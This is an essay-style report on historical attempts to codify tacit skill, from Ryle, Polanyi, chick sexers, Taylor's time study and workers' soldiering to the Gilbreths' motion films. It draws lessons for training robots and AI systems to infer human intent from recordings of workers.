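# What past efforts to codify tacit skill predict about learning human intent from recordings

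## What tacit skill is, and what a recording of it can be used for

Tacit skill is know-how that a person can use but cannot fully put into words, such as keeping a bicycle upright or recognising a face. For more than a century, engineers and managers have tried to codify it, or put it into a form that other people or a machine can use without the skilled person. The newest attempts start from recordings of people at work. A recording can be any stored trace of behaviour, such as a film, tape, decision log, call transcript or screen capture.

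One of the people in these recordings is Shoba Kirubakaran, who packs aprons into plastic wrapping at a textile factory in Karur, in southern India. NPR's *These workers help train robots who could one day steal their jobs* (2026) describes her working with a GoPro that records every gesture of her hands, to train robots to do the job. It was the third time she had worn the camera, and she learned its purpose from NPR's reporter. Objectways, a company in the same town, collects such footage and sells it to AI developers. Memories.ai, a startup that gets similar videos from gig workers, says that three frontier AI labs are among its customers, according to Shao (2026), in *In the Race for Robot Training Data*. O'Connor, in *Training AI models might be the chance for a workplace power play*, traces the ambition behind such recordings to Frederick Taylor, the engineer who sent managers with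 stopwatches onto American factory floors in the early twentieth century.

A robot that only repeated Kirubakaran's gestures would be of little use when an apron arrived torn. It would have to act on what somebody wanted from the packing. The question is whether a machine can use recordings of what people do to learn what they want, and what earlier attempts to capture skill suggest about the answer. In this report, the demonstrator is the person whose behaviour is recorded, and the commissioner is whoever orders the recording and decides how to use it.

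### Knowing how and telling how

The philosopher Gilbert Ryle gave the classic argument that knowing a description of a skill is not the same as having the skill. In *Knowing How and Knowing That* (1945), he attacked the doctrine that an act is intelligent only because the person has first considered some truth about how to act. He imagined a clever chess player who tells a stupid opponent every rule and tactical maxim he can think of. The opponent memorises them all but may still play stupidly, because he also has to see which maxim fits the position and how to apply it, and people can do that well or badly too. A further maxim about applying maxims wouldn't solve the problem, because he would have to apply that one as well, and so on without end. Ryle concluded that knowing how to do something cannot consist in knowing a set of truths about it.

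Ryle thought it was always possible in principle to explain why a skilled person tends to succeed. Cookery books and logic textbooks exist because people have extracted principles from good cooks and good reasoners. Such principles help learners, and Ryle called them "banisters for toddlers".

Some later philosophers, including Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson, have argued that "knowing how" is a kind of "knowing that" after all. Julia Tanney replies, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Some Problems in Contemporary Work on Knowing-How and Knowing-That*, that Ryle used both phrases in a technical sense and that much of the recent debate misreads him. The chess example holds either way. It matters for codification because everything an expert can say may still not be enough to make a novice play well.

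Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher, approached tacit skill from the expert's side. His best-known line, "we can know more than we can tell", comes from *The Tacit Dimension*. Thornton (2020), in *Tacit knowledge second stab*, treats it as a manifesto whose exact meaning is hard to pin down. Polanyi (1962) explains the idea more plainly in *Tacit Knowing*. A cyclist may have no idea how he keeps his balance, or an entirely wrong idea, and still be able to ride. A witness can recognize a face at a glance, but the British police needed a file of 550 slides of eyes, lips and chins to build a likeness, which they used only as one clue among others.

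Polanyi also considered motion studies, which break a skilled performance into its elementary movements. He granted that they can identify some of these movements, which may help in training. But he held that they are always incomplete, because a learner who has mastered the separate movements must still discover the knack of coordinating them.

Polanyi's claim that no analysis of a skill can ever be complete goes much further than the remark that a cyclist cannot say how he balances. Polanyi allowed that someone else might find out how the cyclist does it, but the broader claim rules out a complete analysis by anyone. He bases it on how human pupils learn, and it isn't obvious that the argument carries over to a machine that can practise the coordination for itself.

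### Three reasons a skill stays tacit

Harry Collins, a sociologist who began by studying how scientists learned to build a new type of laser, thinks the word "tacit" covers three different things. *Analysing Tacit Knowledge* separates them by what keeps people from writing them down.

*Relational* tacit knowledge goes unstated only because people keep it secret or don't realize that others need to be told. Much of what the laser builders learned from one another was of this kind. A patient questioner can draw it out gradually.

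*Somatic* tacit knowledge, such as how to balance on a bicycle, is in the body. Cyclists cannot put it into words, but Collins thinks science can in principle make it explicit.

*Collective* tacit knowledge belongs to a community. Collins's example is a master baker. Machines can take over much of the baker's work, but the judgement of how far a loaf may vary and still be acceptable comes from the society that eats the bread. Collins says nobody can make this kind of knowledge explicit "as far as we can foresee", though he adds that he is not making a prophecy.

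He also insists that the three usually occur together, so it is a mistake to classify a whole craft as only one of them. The division is most useful for working out why a particular attempt failed. A better interview or a camera may solve the problem if nobody asked the right question, but more footage of one worker will not help much if the standard belongs to a group and changes as the group does.

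A recent study bears on the collective kind. For *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) collected 317 million human judgements of 2.8 million texts, such as which papers a conference accepted and which answers readers voted up. They compared how well three kinds of model predicted the judgements: programs that run fixed checks, those checks combined with criteria written in words, and a language model trained directly on the texts and judgements. They estimate that checks and words can express at least 85% of the preference in coding, mathematics, law and journalism, and less in peer review and creative writing. The share they cannot express tended to grow with the number of people judging (a correlation of .46), as Collins would expect. The researchers do not claim that this share is tacit knowledge, only that they have ruled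 out several other explanations.

Whether a machine can have tacit knowledge depends partly on the definition. Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, argues that language models can acquire tacit knowledge as the philosopher Martin Davies defines it, meaning rules that a system represents implicitly and that causally affect its behaviour. This is compatible with Collins's view that collective tacit knowledge requires living in a society. The statement "machines cannot have tacit knowledge" is therefore too loose to test without a definition.

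### The chick sexers

Sorting day-old chicks by sex was long a favourite example of a skill that people can't put into words. *The art of chicken sexing* (Horsey, 2002) reports that expert sexers claim to have no idea, in many cases, how they decide. Egg producers want the males removed before they spend money on feed. The sexer opens the chick's vent, looks for about half a second at a bump the size of a pinhead, and decides. Professionals sort about 1,000 chicks an hour with over 98% accuracy. Those interviewed for *Sexing Day-Old Chicks* (Biederman and Shiffrar, 1987) said they had taken between two and six years to reach their best.

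Irving Biederman, a psychologist of perception, had looked at a published set of chick photographs on and off for almost two decades without seeing any difference between the sexes. He and Margaret Shiffrar then watched and interviewed Heimer Carlson, who had sexed 55 million chicks in 50 years, and asked him to circle the part of each photograph that mattered. Once they knew where to look, they saw that a bump there is convex in males and flat or concave in females. Carlson agreed when they showed him a sketch.

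They put this on one sheet of instructions, which explains how to find the spot and takes about a minute to read. According to the sheet, males look round there, "like a ball or watermelon", while females look pointed or flat. Thirty-six people with no experience sorted 18 photographs, nine of each sex, without learning which answers were right. Half of them then read the sheet, and everyone sorted the photographs again in a new order. Five professionals, who averaged 24 years of full-time work, sorted the same photographs.

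| Group | Correct before | Correct after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Novices who read the sheet | 60.5% | 84% |
| Novices who did not | 59.0% | 54.1% |
| Professionals (one sorting) | 72% | – |

The professionals' score looks poor because the photographs showed mostly rare and difficult types. When the scores are weighted by how often each type occurs in real flocks, the professionals get 84.1% and the instructed novices 89.8%. Before instruction, the pictures that novices found hard correlated only weakly with those that professionals found hard (.21), but afterwards the correlation was .82. The sheet therefore seems to have taught the novices much of what the professionals were using, rather than a different method that also worked.

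A minute's reading does not replace years of practice. A sexer with a live chick can press on the bump and watch it change shape, which nobody can do with a photograph. The sheet also leaves out the manual skill of opening the vent without harming the chick. Biederman and Shiffrar thought it highly unlikely that their novices could match professionals in a hatchery. But the experiment does show that a tacit skill can be at least partly codified, since a large part of the visual skill was recognizing one contrast in one place. Some sexers already had words for it, calling males "round" and females "pointy". None of them remembered seeing a simple diagram in training, although Thornton, relying on a history of the trade, says that learners often had diagrams and later stopped needing them.

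The trade also had a good outcome measure, meaning a test of success that does not depend on what the expert did or said. When sexers disagreed about a bird, they cut it open to check its sex.

*Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (Cho, Funk and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4o in the psychologists' place. The model was given recorded maths-tutoring conversations, with replies from both novices and experts, and wrote down the steps the experts follow. Novice tutors who studied those steps came closer to the experts' scores than novices who studied steps that expert tutors had described in interviews. But the scores were ratings of how useful, caring and human the replies sounded, which is a weaker test than cutting the bird open. They didn't measure whether pupils learned more maths.

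### Four uses of a recording

Someone who holds a film of a person at work can do four quite different things with it.

The simplest use is to **replay the movements**, which works when the same movement always amounts to the same act. *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse* (Collins and Thorne, 2026) gives the salute as an example. A greeting is different, because repeating it in the wrong company may come across as a joke or an insult. Physical work has the same problem. An Objectways employee told NPR that a robot trained to grip the steel plates common in India would smash an American ceramic plate if it used the same pressure.

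Another use is to **extract rules**, as Biederman and Shiffrar did. People can read rules, argue about them and correct them. But somebody still has to apply them, as Ryle's example of the chess player shows.

A developer can instead **copy the policy**. A policy is a rule, written or learned, that gives an action for each situation. *Imitation*, or behavioural cloning, means training a policy to do what the demonstrator did in similar recorded situations. Nobody has to explain why the demonstrator did it, which helps when the demonstrator can't. But the policy copies everything the demonstrator did, including actions that served some other purpose. Biederman and Shiffrar mention that sexers could hide possible mistakes by classing doubtful chicks as male, presumably because nobody would look at a discarded male again. One hatchery in the 1960s paid sexers a cent for each correct bird and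 charged them 35 cents for each error. A policy trained on the decisions of sexers who hid mistakes this way would also class doubtful chicks as male.

The most ambitious use of a recording is to **infer the goal**. A *reward function* is a formula that scores how good each situation or action is. *Reward learning* means estimating this formula from what people do, choose or say. *Inverse reinforcement learning*, one type of reward learning, means finding a reward function that would make the recorded behaviour sensible. A machine with the right reward function could work out how to reach the goal, even in situations that the demonstrator never met.

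Inferring the right goal is difficult because the sexers' decisions may fit "sort the birds correctly" and "avoid the 35-cent charge" about equally well. Yuan (2026) makes the general point in *Modelling Expert Cognition Beyond Behaviour* that similar actions can come from different reasoning. *Identifiability* is the question of whether even unlimited data could single out one goal, and researchers have since put it into formulas.

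### Whose intent

"Intent" can mean three things here. It can mean the immediate goal of an act, such as Kirubakaran's goal of getting this apron into its wrapping. It can mean the demonstrator's own purpose in doing the work. Kirubakaran earns $90 a month, has used the money to help raise two sons, and told NPR that this is the only job she knows how to do. Or it can mean the purpose of whoever set the task, in this case a factory filling an order for the brand Designs by Danica.

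While she does the packing, her work serves all three purposes. If a robot takes over, the aprons still get wrapped and the factory still fills its order, but her own purpose fails completely. A developer who says that a system has learned "human intent" from her footage therefore has to say which intent. Film of her hands is decent evidence about the immediate goal but almost none about her sons. The commissioner had a fourth purpose, to train robots, which is why the footage exists. The packer did not know of it, so it can hardly have guided her hands.

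### What would count as a correct prediction

Past efforts to codify skill can support a prediction about today's recording programmes only if we can say in advance what result would count against it. Suppose an earlier method captured what people did in familiar situations but missed what they would have done in unfamiliar ones, because the recording lacked that information. The prediction is confirmed if a system trained on recordings today fails in unfamiliar situations for the same reason. A failure with another cause, such as a robot dropping an apron because its motors are weak, doesn't confirm it. The prediction is wrong if the system copes with situations its recordings never covered, as shown by a measure of outcomes and not just by its resemblance to the expert.

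The test for inferred goals should be stricter. Almost any plausible goal will fit the behaviour it was inferred from, so the goal must still match what a specified person wants after circumstances change.

*Output restriction* is workers holding back effort or knowledge because of how others will use the record. History also suggests that demonstrators who learn the purpose of a recording will sometimes change what they do on camera. If they carry on exactly as before, this prediction is wrong. Footage from workers who, like Kirubakaran, didn't know the purpose can't test it.

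Even a run of correct predictions would be weak evidence. The episodes are few, later engineers often knew the earlier work, and anyone choosing the episodes today already knows how each one ended. Conditions have also changed, since developers now want millions of hours of footage, far more than any stopwatch study could supply. Sceptics also have a poor record in this field, and Collins and Thorne, who are sceptics themselves, concede that critics had declared most of AI's startling breakthroughs impossible. The fact that an earlier method failed should therefore count for little, but the reason it failed is more useful because one can check whether that reason still applies.

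## 1880s–1950s: Taylor's time study and how workers responded to being timed

As foreman of the machine shop at the Midvale Steel Company in Philadelphia, Frederick Taylor reckoned that the men under him together had ten times his knowledge and skill. They had picked it up by word of mouth or by watching one another. In *Principles of Scientific Management*, Taylor (1911) says that a trade might have fifty or a hundred ways of doing the same small task, and that practically nobody had codified them. He wanted managers to codify them by "classifying, tabulating, and reducing this knowledge to rules, laws, and formulae". They would then plan each man's work at least a day ahead and give him written instructions on how to do it and how long to take.

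For a simple trade, he advised starting with ten or fifteen especially skilful men, preferably from different firms and parts of the country. An observer times each man's movements, drops the slow and useless ones, and joins the quickest into a single series, which becomes the standard for everyone. None of the fifteen need ever have worked that way. Polanyi's objection, that a learner must still find the knack of coordinating the movements, is especially strong here, because no expert has yet shown that these movements go together. (Frank and Lillian Gilbreth, who filmed workers, had their own quarrel with Taylor over method.)

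In his earlier book *Shop Management* (1903), Taylor wrote that any class of work could profitably undergo time study "except such operations as take place in the head of the worker". He then added that he had seen someone time boys solving mathematics problems. Kijne, in *Time and Motion Study*, traces time study to a mathematics teacher at Taylor's school who used a stopwatch in this way.

### A time study, step by step

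Dwight Merrick, a machinist who worked with Taylor from 1898, published a complete example of a time study in *Time Studies as a Basis for Rate Setting* (1920). He timed a man shaping part of the bolt of a military rifle, an operation the factory would repeat hundreds of thousands of times.

| Step | In the rifle example | What the observer has to judge |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Divide the job | Eight elements, such as returning the machine's table | How finely to divide it |
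| Time each element | 40 pieces, in hundredths of a minute | How many pieces are enough |
| Discard odd readings | One reading of 0.03 minutes for returning the table dropped; the rest average 0.0505 | Which readings are abnormal |
| Rate the worker's pace | Averages reduced to a "selected minimum", 0.475 minutes for all eight elements | Whether he is working at his best pace |
| Add allowances | 41% for fatigue and delays gives 0.67; preparation, oiling and washing bring it to 0.779 | How much is fair (Merrick calls his 25% margin on preparation "arbitrary") |
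| Set the rate | About 77 pieces an hour, at a price per piece | How hard the task should be |

In the fourth step, Merrick divides each element's average time by its shortest acceptable time and calls the result the deviation. He then averages the deviations of all the elements and divides each element's average time by the result. Average workers in a good rhythm have deviations between 1.20 and 1.30. With an average deviation of 1.25, the 0.0505 minutes for returning the table would fall to about 0.040. Nobody expects a worker to keep up these reduced times all day, which is why the allowances follow.

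Dividing by the deviation corrects for an unsteady pace but not for a consistently slow one. If the rifle worker had taken a third longer over every element, his averages and minimums would both have risen by a third, the deviation would have stayed the same, and the selected minimum would have been 0.633 minutes instead of 0.475. An observer could not tell from the readings alone whether the worker was slow or the job took that long. Merrick warns that experienced operators can time themselves so skilfully that they produce a low deviation, and he leaves it to the observer to notice.

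Some movements are too quick to time individually, so Taylor timed several in a row and worked out the separate times by algebra. Loading pig iron, for example, has four elements: picking up the bar, walking to the truck, putting the bar down and walking back. The observer times three consecutive elements together, starting from each element in turn. The four totals add up to three full cycles, so a third of their sum is the time for one cycle. Subtracting each total from the cycle time gives the time for the missing element.

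Timing the elements in pairs doesn't work. If picking up and putting down each took a hundredth of a minute longer, and each walk a hundredth less, every pair would have the same total as before, so no number of paired timings could show how long it took to pick up the bar. This is a small case of the identifiability problem. Taylor was surprised to find that some of his equations had no usable solution. Carl Barth, the best mathematician among his associates, found the rule, reported in *Shop Management*, that the number of elements timed together must have no common factor with the number in the cycle.

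Taylor thought that deciding how hard to make the task was one of the most difficult decisions, and algebra could not settle it. He usually chose a task that required a first-class man to do his best, with a good bonus for finishing it. But he would set a somewhat easier task in a small country town than in Philadelphia, which had a better supply of workers. So the standard time also reflected the employer's judgement of what it could get people to do.

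Taylor and Barth disagreed about who could do the timing. Taylor thought ordinary men with a stopwatch and a ruled notebook could time most trades. Barth, in his foreword to Merrick's book, wrote that a clerk could not do it, because nobody can study motions without appreciating their purpose. One of Taylor's own stories supports Barth. Taylor asked an assistant to write instructions for overhauling boilers, and the assistant failed. Taylor then overhauled a set of boilers himself, timing each element, and found that he lost much of the time to working in a cramped position. He had special tools made, along with pads for the elbows, knees and hips. By his account, the cost of the job fell from $62 to $11.

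### Experiments on metal instead of machinists

Taylor's other long project at Midvale concerned how fast a machinist should run the machine and what feed to use, meaning how far the tool advances with each turn or stroke. Good machinists made these choices from experience on every job. Taylor ran cutting experiments on steel instead of recording what they chose.

Taylor started his metal-cutting experiments in 1880 and expected to finish in six months. They took about 26 years, with interruptions, and he published them as *On the Art of Cutting Metals* in 1906–07. He and his colleagues used ten experimental machines, recorded between 30,000 and 50,000 trials and cut more than 800,000 pounds of metal into chips. They found twelve variables that affected the results. To measure one, they had to hold the other eleven constant, which Taylor says was much harder than the measurement itself.

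Some variables mattered far more than others. A machinist could cut very soft steel a hundred times as fast as semi-hardened steel, and a stream of water on the tool raised the speed by 41%. Changing the tool's lip angle from 68 to 61 degrees added only 2.3%. One of the simpler formulas was

V = 90 / T^(1/8)

where V is the cutting speed and T is how long the tool must last before regrinding. A tool that only has to last 20 minutes can run faster than one that has to last 90, by a factor of 4.5^(1/8), or about 1.21. Taylor's list of variables gives 1.20 for the same comparison.

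Solving the full problem took a good mathematician two to six hours, often longer than the job itself. Barth's slide rule, finished around 1900, cut this to under half a minute, and machinists who knew no mathematics used it every day.

Taylor describes a first-class mechanic who had run the same machine at one firm for ten or twelve years. After Taylor's team changed the machine's pulleys and tools and worked out its speeds with slide rules, it did the same work between two and a half and nine times as fast. Taylor told such stories to win people over, so the figures deserve some caution, but his explanation is convincing. The machine's makers had guessed at its speeds, and the mechanic would have needed new pulleys to reach the right ones. Even a perfect recording of his work would not have included the best speed, because he had never used it, and a policy trained to imitate him would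 have copied the speeds the makers had guessed.

The experiments had a clear outcome measure, which was how fast the tool removed metal without wearing out too soon. Timing also couldn't change how the steel behaved, as it could with workers. But an outcome measure is only useful once somebody has decided what outcome they want. Taylor had inspectors teach machinists to finish a piece carefully only where that mattered, and to be "rough and quick" elsewhere. The experiments couldn't show which parts of a piece needed accuracy, since that depends on what the customer needs the piece for.

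Taylor also looked for a law governing how heavy labour tires workers. He paid two strong labourers double wages and told them he would fire either one immediately for trying to deceive the observers. A college graduate timed all their motions, and Taylor's team converted each day's work into foot-pounds of energy. The team found no steady relation between the energy a man used and how tired he got, either in this series of experiments or in two later ones, the last of which was very thorough.

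Barth then plotted the data as curves and found that fatigue depended on the share of the day a man spent under load. He could be under load for up to 43% of the day with a 92-pound bar, and up to 58% with half a bar. Standing still with a bar tires the arms but does no mechanical work, so measuring foot-pounds had left it out. If Taylor's account is right, his records already contained the information, but he had been calculating the wrong quantity from them.

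### Why workers held back

Taylor had good reason to expect deception. At Midvale the machinists had agreed to do only about a third of a good day's work. They told every newcomer the agreed pace and drove out anyone who wouldn't keep to it. When Taylor became their gang boss, he tried to break the agreement by firing men, lowering wages and cutting piece prices. The machinists broke their machines and blamed him for overstraining the equipment. After about three years, output had in many cases doubled. Friends among the workmen asked him whether it was in their interest to produce more, and he told them that in their place he would resist it too.

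Workers called this holding back "soldiering", and Taylor thought most of it was a sensible calculation. In his account, an employer decided the most that a class of worker ought to earn in a day. If a pieceworker showed that he could make more pieces, the employer sooner or later cut the price of each piece, and everybody had to work harder for the same money. But employers rarely did this without a record of somebody doing the job faster, so every worker had an interest in preventing such a record. Taylor wrote that most deliberate soldiering was aimed at "keeping their employers ignorant of how fast work can be done". He expected workers who discovered a better method to keep it secret too, because they could earn more that way.

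The effect could be large. In one case in *Shop Management*, men produced ten pieces a day for years under Taylor's differential rate, which paid a higher price per piece to those who completed the full task. When the firm returned to ordinary piecework, output immediately fell to between six and eight pieces a day and stayed there for several years. Taylor uses this case to promote his pay scheme, but an observer who recorded only the later years would also have badly underestimated what the men could do.

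One way around the problem was to hide the watch. Sanford Thompson, who spent six years timing the building trades, designed a "watch book" that looked like a leather pocket notebook and held up to three stopwatches, which he could work by pressing on the cover. Taylor said that he did not believe in spying on workmen and that it was generally best to tell them, but he recommended the watch book for cases where telling them would "only result in a row". By 1920 Merrick insisted that observers explain the purpose first and try to get the worker's full consent, because surprise studies had damaged the method's reputation. Merrick's rifle worker also got a written guarantee that the company would not change the time allowed while the method stayed the same.

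### Watertown, Hoxie and Congress

Merrick had introduced his methods at places including the Watertown Arsenal, an Army plant in Massachusetts. In August 1911 the moulders in its foundry went on strike after the arsenal dismissed one of them for refusing to be timed. They went back to work about a week later, but the House of Representatives set up a committee to investigate Taylor's system.

Taylor told the committee in January 1912 that scientific management was a "complete mental revolution" among workers and managers, not "holding a stop watch on a man". Nelson (1992), in *A Mental Revolution*, sees this claim as partly a defence against criticism of firms that had adopted Taylor's methods piecemeal. Workers mainly feared that time study would become a pretext for cutting their pay, and in many cases they were right. Nelson (1995), in *Industrial Engineering and the Industrial Enterprise,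 1890-1940*, blames the strikes at Watertown and two private firms on managers who could not resist using time study to cut costs quickly.

The federal Commission on Industrial Relations then asked the economist Robert Hoxie to investigate. Robert Valentine, an expert on employment management, and John Frey, a labour expert from the moulders' union, went with him. Both men signed his conclusions, according to a Japanese study of the report, *｢ホクシー報告書｣ と科学的管理*. Hoxie's book, *Scientific Management and Labor* (1915), found that time study was much less scientific in practice than its promoters said. The result depended on which worker the observer chose, how many readings he took, which ones he threw out and how generous he was with allowances. Merrick also left most of these steps to judgement. *Efficiency Methods*, an early British handbook, describes Hoxie's book as mostly "very searching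 criticism".

In 1915 Congress barred the Army and Navy from using their appropriations to pay anyone to time government workers with a stopwatch. It kept renewing the ban into the late 1940s. The ban did not apply to private firms.

### Donald Roy's machine shop

In 1944 the sociologist Donald Roy took a job as a drill operator in an American machine shop, and for about ten months he kept notes on what he and the other operators did. He published his findings in articles including "Quota Restriction and Goldbricking in a Machine Shop" (1952), collected in French in *Un sociologue à l'usine*.

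The shop paid by the piece but guaranteed operators 85 cents an hour. The operators treated $1.25 an hour, or $10 for an eight-hour day, as the most anyone should turn in, and they warned Roy that if he went above it, the time-study men would retime the job. On an easy job, which they called "gravy", they would reach the quota early and waste the rest of the shift, which Roy called quota restriction. On a "stinker", where the price was too low to earn much more than the guarantee, they slowed right down and took the 85 cents, a practice known as goldbricking. Roy's own piecework earnings fell into two clusters, one near the quota and one well below it.

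The men were doing much less than they could on both the easy jobs and the hard ones. A manager who looked only at the production records might conclude that $1.25 an hour was about the limit of their ability on the easy jobs, and that they became lazy or incompetent on the hard ones. Their behaviour makes sense only to someone who knows what they expected the time-study men to do, and Roy knew because they told him. In Collins's terms, this was relational tacit knowledge, which the operators kept from the people measuring them.

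Roy studied one shop in wartime, when workers were hard to replace, so his figures may not hold elsewhere. But the Midvale machinists had done much the same thing more than sixty years earlier, for the same reason. In both shops the men held back because they expected management to use a record of faster work against them. If they had trusted a guarantee like the one Merrick's rifle worker received, they would have had less reason to. (Researchers have recently begun to test the same calculation on present-day workers.)

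### What Taylor's system did in practice

Some of the large productivity gains that Taylor's admirers credit to him were real, but there is little evidence that codifying workers' skill produced them. His immediate associates introduced his system in nearly two hundred American businesses between 1901 and 1915. Nelson finds that most executives were satisfied, but that the improvements came overwhelmingly from removing delays and bottlenecks, improving communications and paying incentives, rather than from new ways of doing the work. In a third of the factories, the consultants caused so much controversy that they never made any time studies. The story of Taylor's most famous success, in which a labourer he called Schmidt went from loading 12½ to 47½ tons of pig iron a day, is largely apocryphal.

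Harry Braverman argued in *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974) that the real purpose of Taylor's methods was control. In his account, managers gathered the workers' knowledge, separated planning from doing, and used their monopoly of the knowledge to dictate each step of the work. Some of Taylor's writing supports this reading. The new rules were to "replace the judgment of the individual workman", and Taylor thought planning and doing mostly needed different types of men.

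Taylor replied that instruction no more diminishes a worker than it does a surgeon, who also learns under close supervision. He added that labourers would rise to do machinists' work and the best machinists would become specialist foremen who taught the others. But according to Nelson, few firms adopted his system of specialist foremen, so there can't have been many of these posts.

Nelson's evidence also fits poorly with Braverman's account. Even fewer firms tried to replace skilled workers' expertise with management systems, and at least half of the employees in these companies were essentially onlookers. Foremen and other supervisors lost much of their authority. Until at least 1915, the transfer of knowledge that Braverman describes was more an ambition than a usual result. A defender of Braverman could answer that such a change would take longer.

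Metal cutting is the best evidence for Braverman's argument. Where firms used the slide rules as Taylor intended, a specialist in the planning department chose the speeds, a decision the machinist used to make. But the specialist's answers came from decades of experiments on steel, so firms could take the decision from the machinist without extracting his knowledge.

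## 1912–1940s: Filming movements, and what the variation between them revealed

A stopwatch measures only how long a movement takes. Frank Gilbreth, a building contractor, and his wife Lillian, a psychologist, spent the 1910s developing instruments that recorded the movement itself. They started out as allies of Taylor and became his competitors.

Frank traced his interest to July 1885, when he began construction work between two expert bricklayers assigned to teach him the trade. *Motion Models* (Gilbreth and Gilbreth, 1915) describes his puzzlement that the two men taught him different methods and that neither man used the method he taught. When Frank watched the first one closely, he found three sets of motions for the same job, one for teaching a beginner, one for working slowly and one for working fast. The other bricklayer also had three sets, and Frank later reported the same of practically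 every worker he observed.

The story supported Frank's claim that he had invented motion study before he met Taylor. The historian Brian Price, writing in Nelson's collection, says that by 1915 Frank was rewriting his autobiography to show this. But the observation is plausible, and it matters to anyone who records an expert, because a bricklayer who lays a brick for a pupil or a camera may demonstrate a method that he never uses when building a wall.

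### From film to therbligs

The Gilbreths first filmed workers in front of a background ruled into squares, with a fast-running clock in the picture, a method they called *micromotion study*. An analyst could read the time of each movement off the film without relying on someone to work a stopwatch. Slowing the film also let a learner study a movement the worker had made at full speed, instead of the version the worker used for teaching. But the film didn't clearly show the path of the hand.

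To capture the path of a worker's hand, the Gilbreths attached a tiny electric light to it and took one long exposure while he did the job. The light drew a bright line on the photograph, and a line full of twists suggested wasted movement. They then made the light flash at equal intervals, which turned the line into a row of spots that were farther apart where the hand moved faster. Later they made each spot pointed to show the direction of travel. Two cameras set slightly apart produced a pair of photographs that showed the path in three dimensions through a stereoscope. The Gilbreths named this timed light trace the *chronocyclegraph* and called it "a perfect record".

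A class of learners found it hard to follow the same trace through separate stereoscopes, so the Gilbreths turned the traces into wire models. The maker looked through the stereoscope and bent a wire until it matched the trace. He painted it black, with white spots for the flashes, and photographed it from the original camera's position to check the match. A beginner could run his fingers along the wire while counting to keep the right speed, and an expert would study it for possible improvements.

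The Gilbreths had large ambitions for these models. They thought every field of education lacked accurate records of behaviour that could serve "as data for predicting behavior" and for teaching. They outlined an experiment, which was to teach groups of people by different methods, make wire models of their movements at several stages, and compare the wires. But *Motion Models* reports no results from such an experiment. Comparing a learner's wire with the standard one would show how closely his movements matched the standard, but not how well he had built his wall.

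Their argument that this gap didn't matter assumed that the same movement always has the same result. They reasoned that an engineer first decides what quality of work he wants, then defines the standard method as the most efficient way of producing it, so anyone who performs that method at the standard speed must produce that quality. But a bricklayer who moved his hand identically over wet and stiff mortar would set the two bricks at different depths.

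A light on the hand also leaves out how hard the worker is gripping and what he is looking at. By 1915 the Gilbreths had a list of elementary motions that covered some of this. They called them *therbligs*, which is roughly their surname backwards. Price gives the sixteen categories:

- **Finding and taking hold:** search, find, select, grasp
- **Moving:** transport loaded, transport empty, release load
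- **Doing the work:** position, pre-position for the next operation, assemble, use, disassemble, inspect
- **Not working:** unavoidable delay, avoidable delay, rest

An analyst went through the film or light traces, labelled what each part of the body was doing and plotted the labels against time. If the chart showed one hand only holding a component while the other worked, Frank Gilbreth would rearrange the job so that both hands were busy.

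Several of these categories cannot be assigned from movement alone. A film can show a hand hovering over a tray of screws, but the analyst has to decide whether the worker is searching, selecting or inspecting, and that depends on what the worker is trying to do. Calling a delay "avoidable" depends on what the analyst thinks the worker should have been doing. So the Gilbreths removed human judgement from the timing but still needed it for the labelling. Barth's point about needing to know a motion's purpose applied to film as well.

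### Where the bricklaying gains came from

The Gilbreths' most famous result was in bricklaying, and Frank obtained it several years before he developed micromotion study. He claimed to have cut the motions needed to lay a brick from as many as eighteen to as few as four. Taylor's *Principles of Scientific Management* reported that selected bricklayers who had become skilful in the new method averaged 350 bricks an hour, a little under three times the average of 120 by the old methods in that part of the country. George Iles, in his introduction to the Gilbreths' *Applied Motion Study* (1917), put the increase at "almost four-fold". Taylor compared picked, trained men with the general run of bricklayers, so selection may explain some of the difference.

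Much of the rest came from changes to the job. Frank had designed an adjustable scaffold that kept the masons level with the wall as it rose, so they no longer had to stoop. According to Taylor, labourers also sorted the bricks beforehand and stacked them on a frame with the best edge up, so the bricklayer didn't have to turn each one over to look at it. They mixed the mortar so that he could press a brick into place by hand instead of tapping it with his trowel. Most of these motions disappeared from the bricklayer's work because the new equipment made them unnecessary or a cheaper worker now did them.

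Frank learned which motions were worth removing by studying bricklayers, but an exact copy of the best bricklayer in America would still have stooped, turned the brick over and tapped it. Nobody seems to have tried the old motions on the new scaffold, or the new motions on an old one, so it is impossible to say how much the motions and the scaffold each contributed. Similarly, Taylor's mechanic needed new pulleys before he could run his machine at its best speed.

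The New England Butt Company in Providence, which made braiding machines, was the first factory to test the filming. In December 1912 Frank told the American Society of Mechanical Engineers that micromotion study had raised output from 11 or 12 machines per assembler per day to 60. Price found from the company correspondence that Frank had done most of the work by ordinary observation, before his film laboratory was ready. He raised output per assembler by giving the slow parts of the job to other workers, whom the figure left out. He still set piece rates with a stopwatch, because he couldn't light the factory well enough to film.

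Frank also moved the filming to a separate room and paid workers a bonus for taking part. He hoped to avoid trouble like the strikes that bricklayers had won on two of his building sites. This may have made the workers more willing, but it also meant he was recording them away from their workmates and usual surroundings, for extra money. His own experience in 1885 was a reason to doubt that they would work there exactly as they did on the shop floor.

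### Did the filmed methods last?

The break between the Gilbreths and Taylor came in 1914. Frank had left a job at a handkerchief manufacturer to take a contract in Berlin, and the owners complained to Taylor about the pace and quality of his work. Taylor arranged for one of his followers, Horace Hathaway, to finish the job, which Frank took as an act of hostility. Professional jealousy and competition for clients made the quarrel worse, but the two sides also disagreed about how to time work. In December 1920 the Gilbreths told the Taylor Society that a person pressing a button could never produce accurate times. Merrick admitted that he had often wished for something better for detailed work. Barth defended the older method, replying that people still used magnifying glasses after the microscope was invented.

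The psychologist Charles Myers, who headed Britain's National Institute of Industrial Psychology, had a more basic objection. The Gilbreths described their work as a quest for "the one best way". Myers answered in 1923 that "there is no One Best Way", because people differ in body and mind and cannot all keep to the same method. The Gilbreths conceded that they had never seen two workers use exactly the same motions, but they still wanted every worker to learn the standard way first and to depart from it only if the efficiency engineer approved.

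There is little evidence on whether workers who learned a filmed method kept using it. At the Pierce-Arrow car company in 1919, Frank's assistants cut the time to assemble a carburettor from 7.2 hours to one hour under experimental conditions, but a new company president revoked the contract. Clients cancelled five of the six most important contracts Frank held between 1918 and his death in 1924. This was not always because of his methods. One client had run short of money in the post-war depression, and another gave up after its workers refused to be timed. But the cancellations left few chances to check whether the same workers were still using the methods a year or two later.

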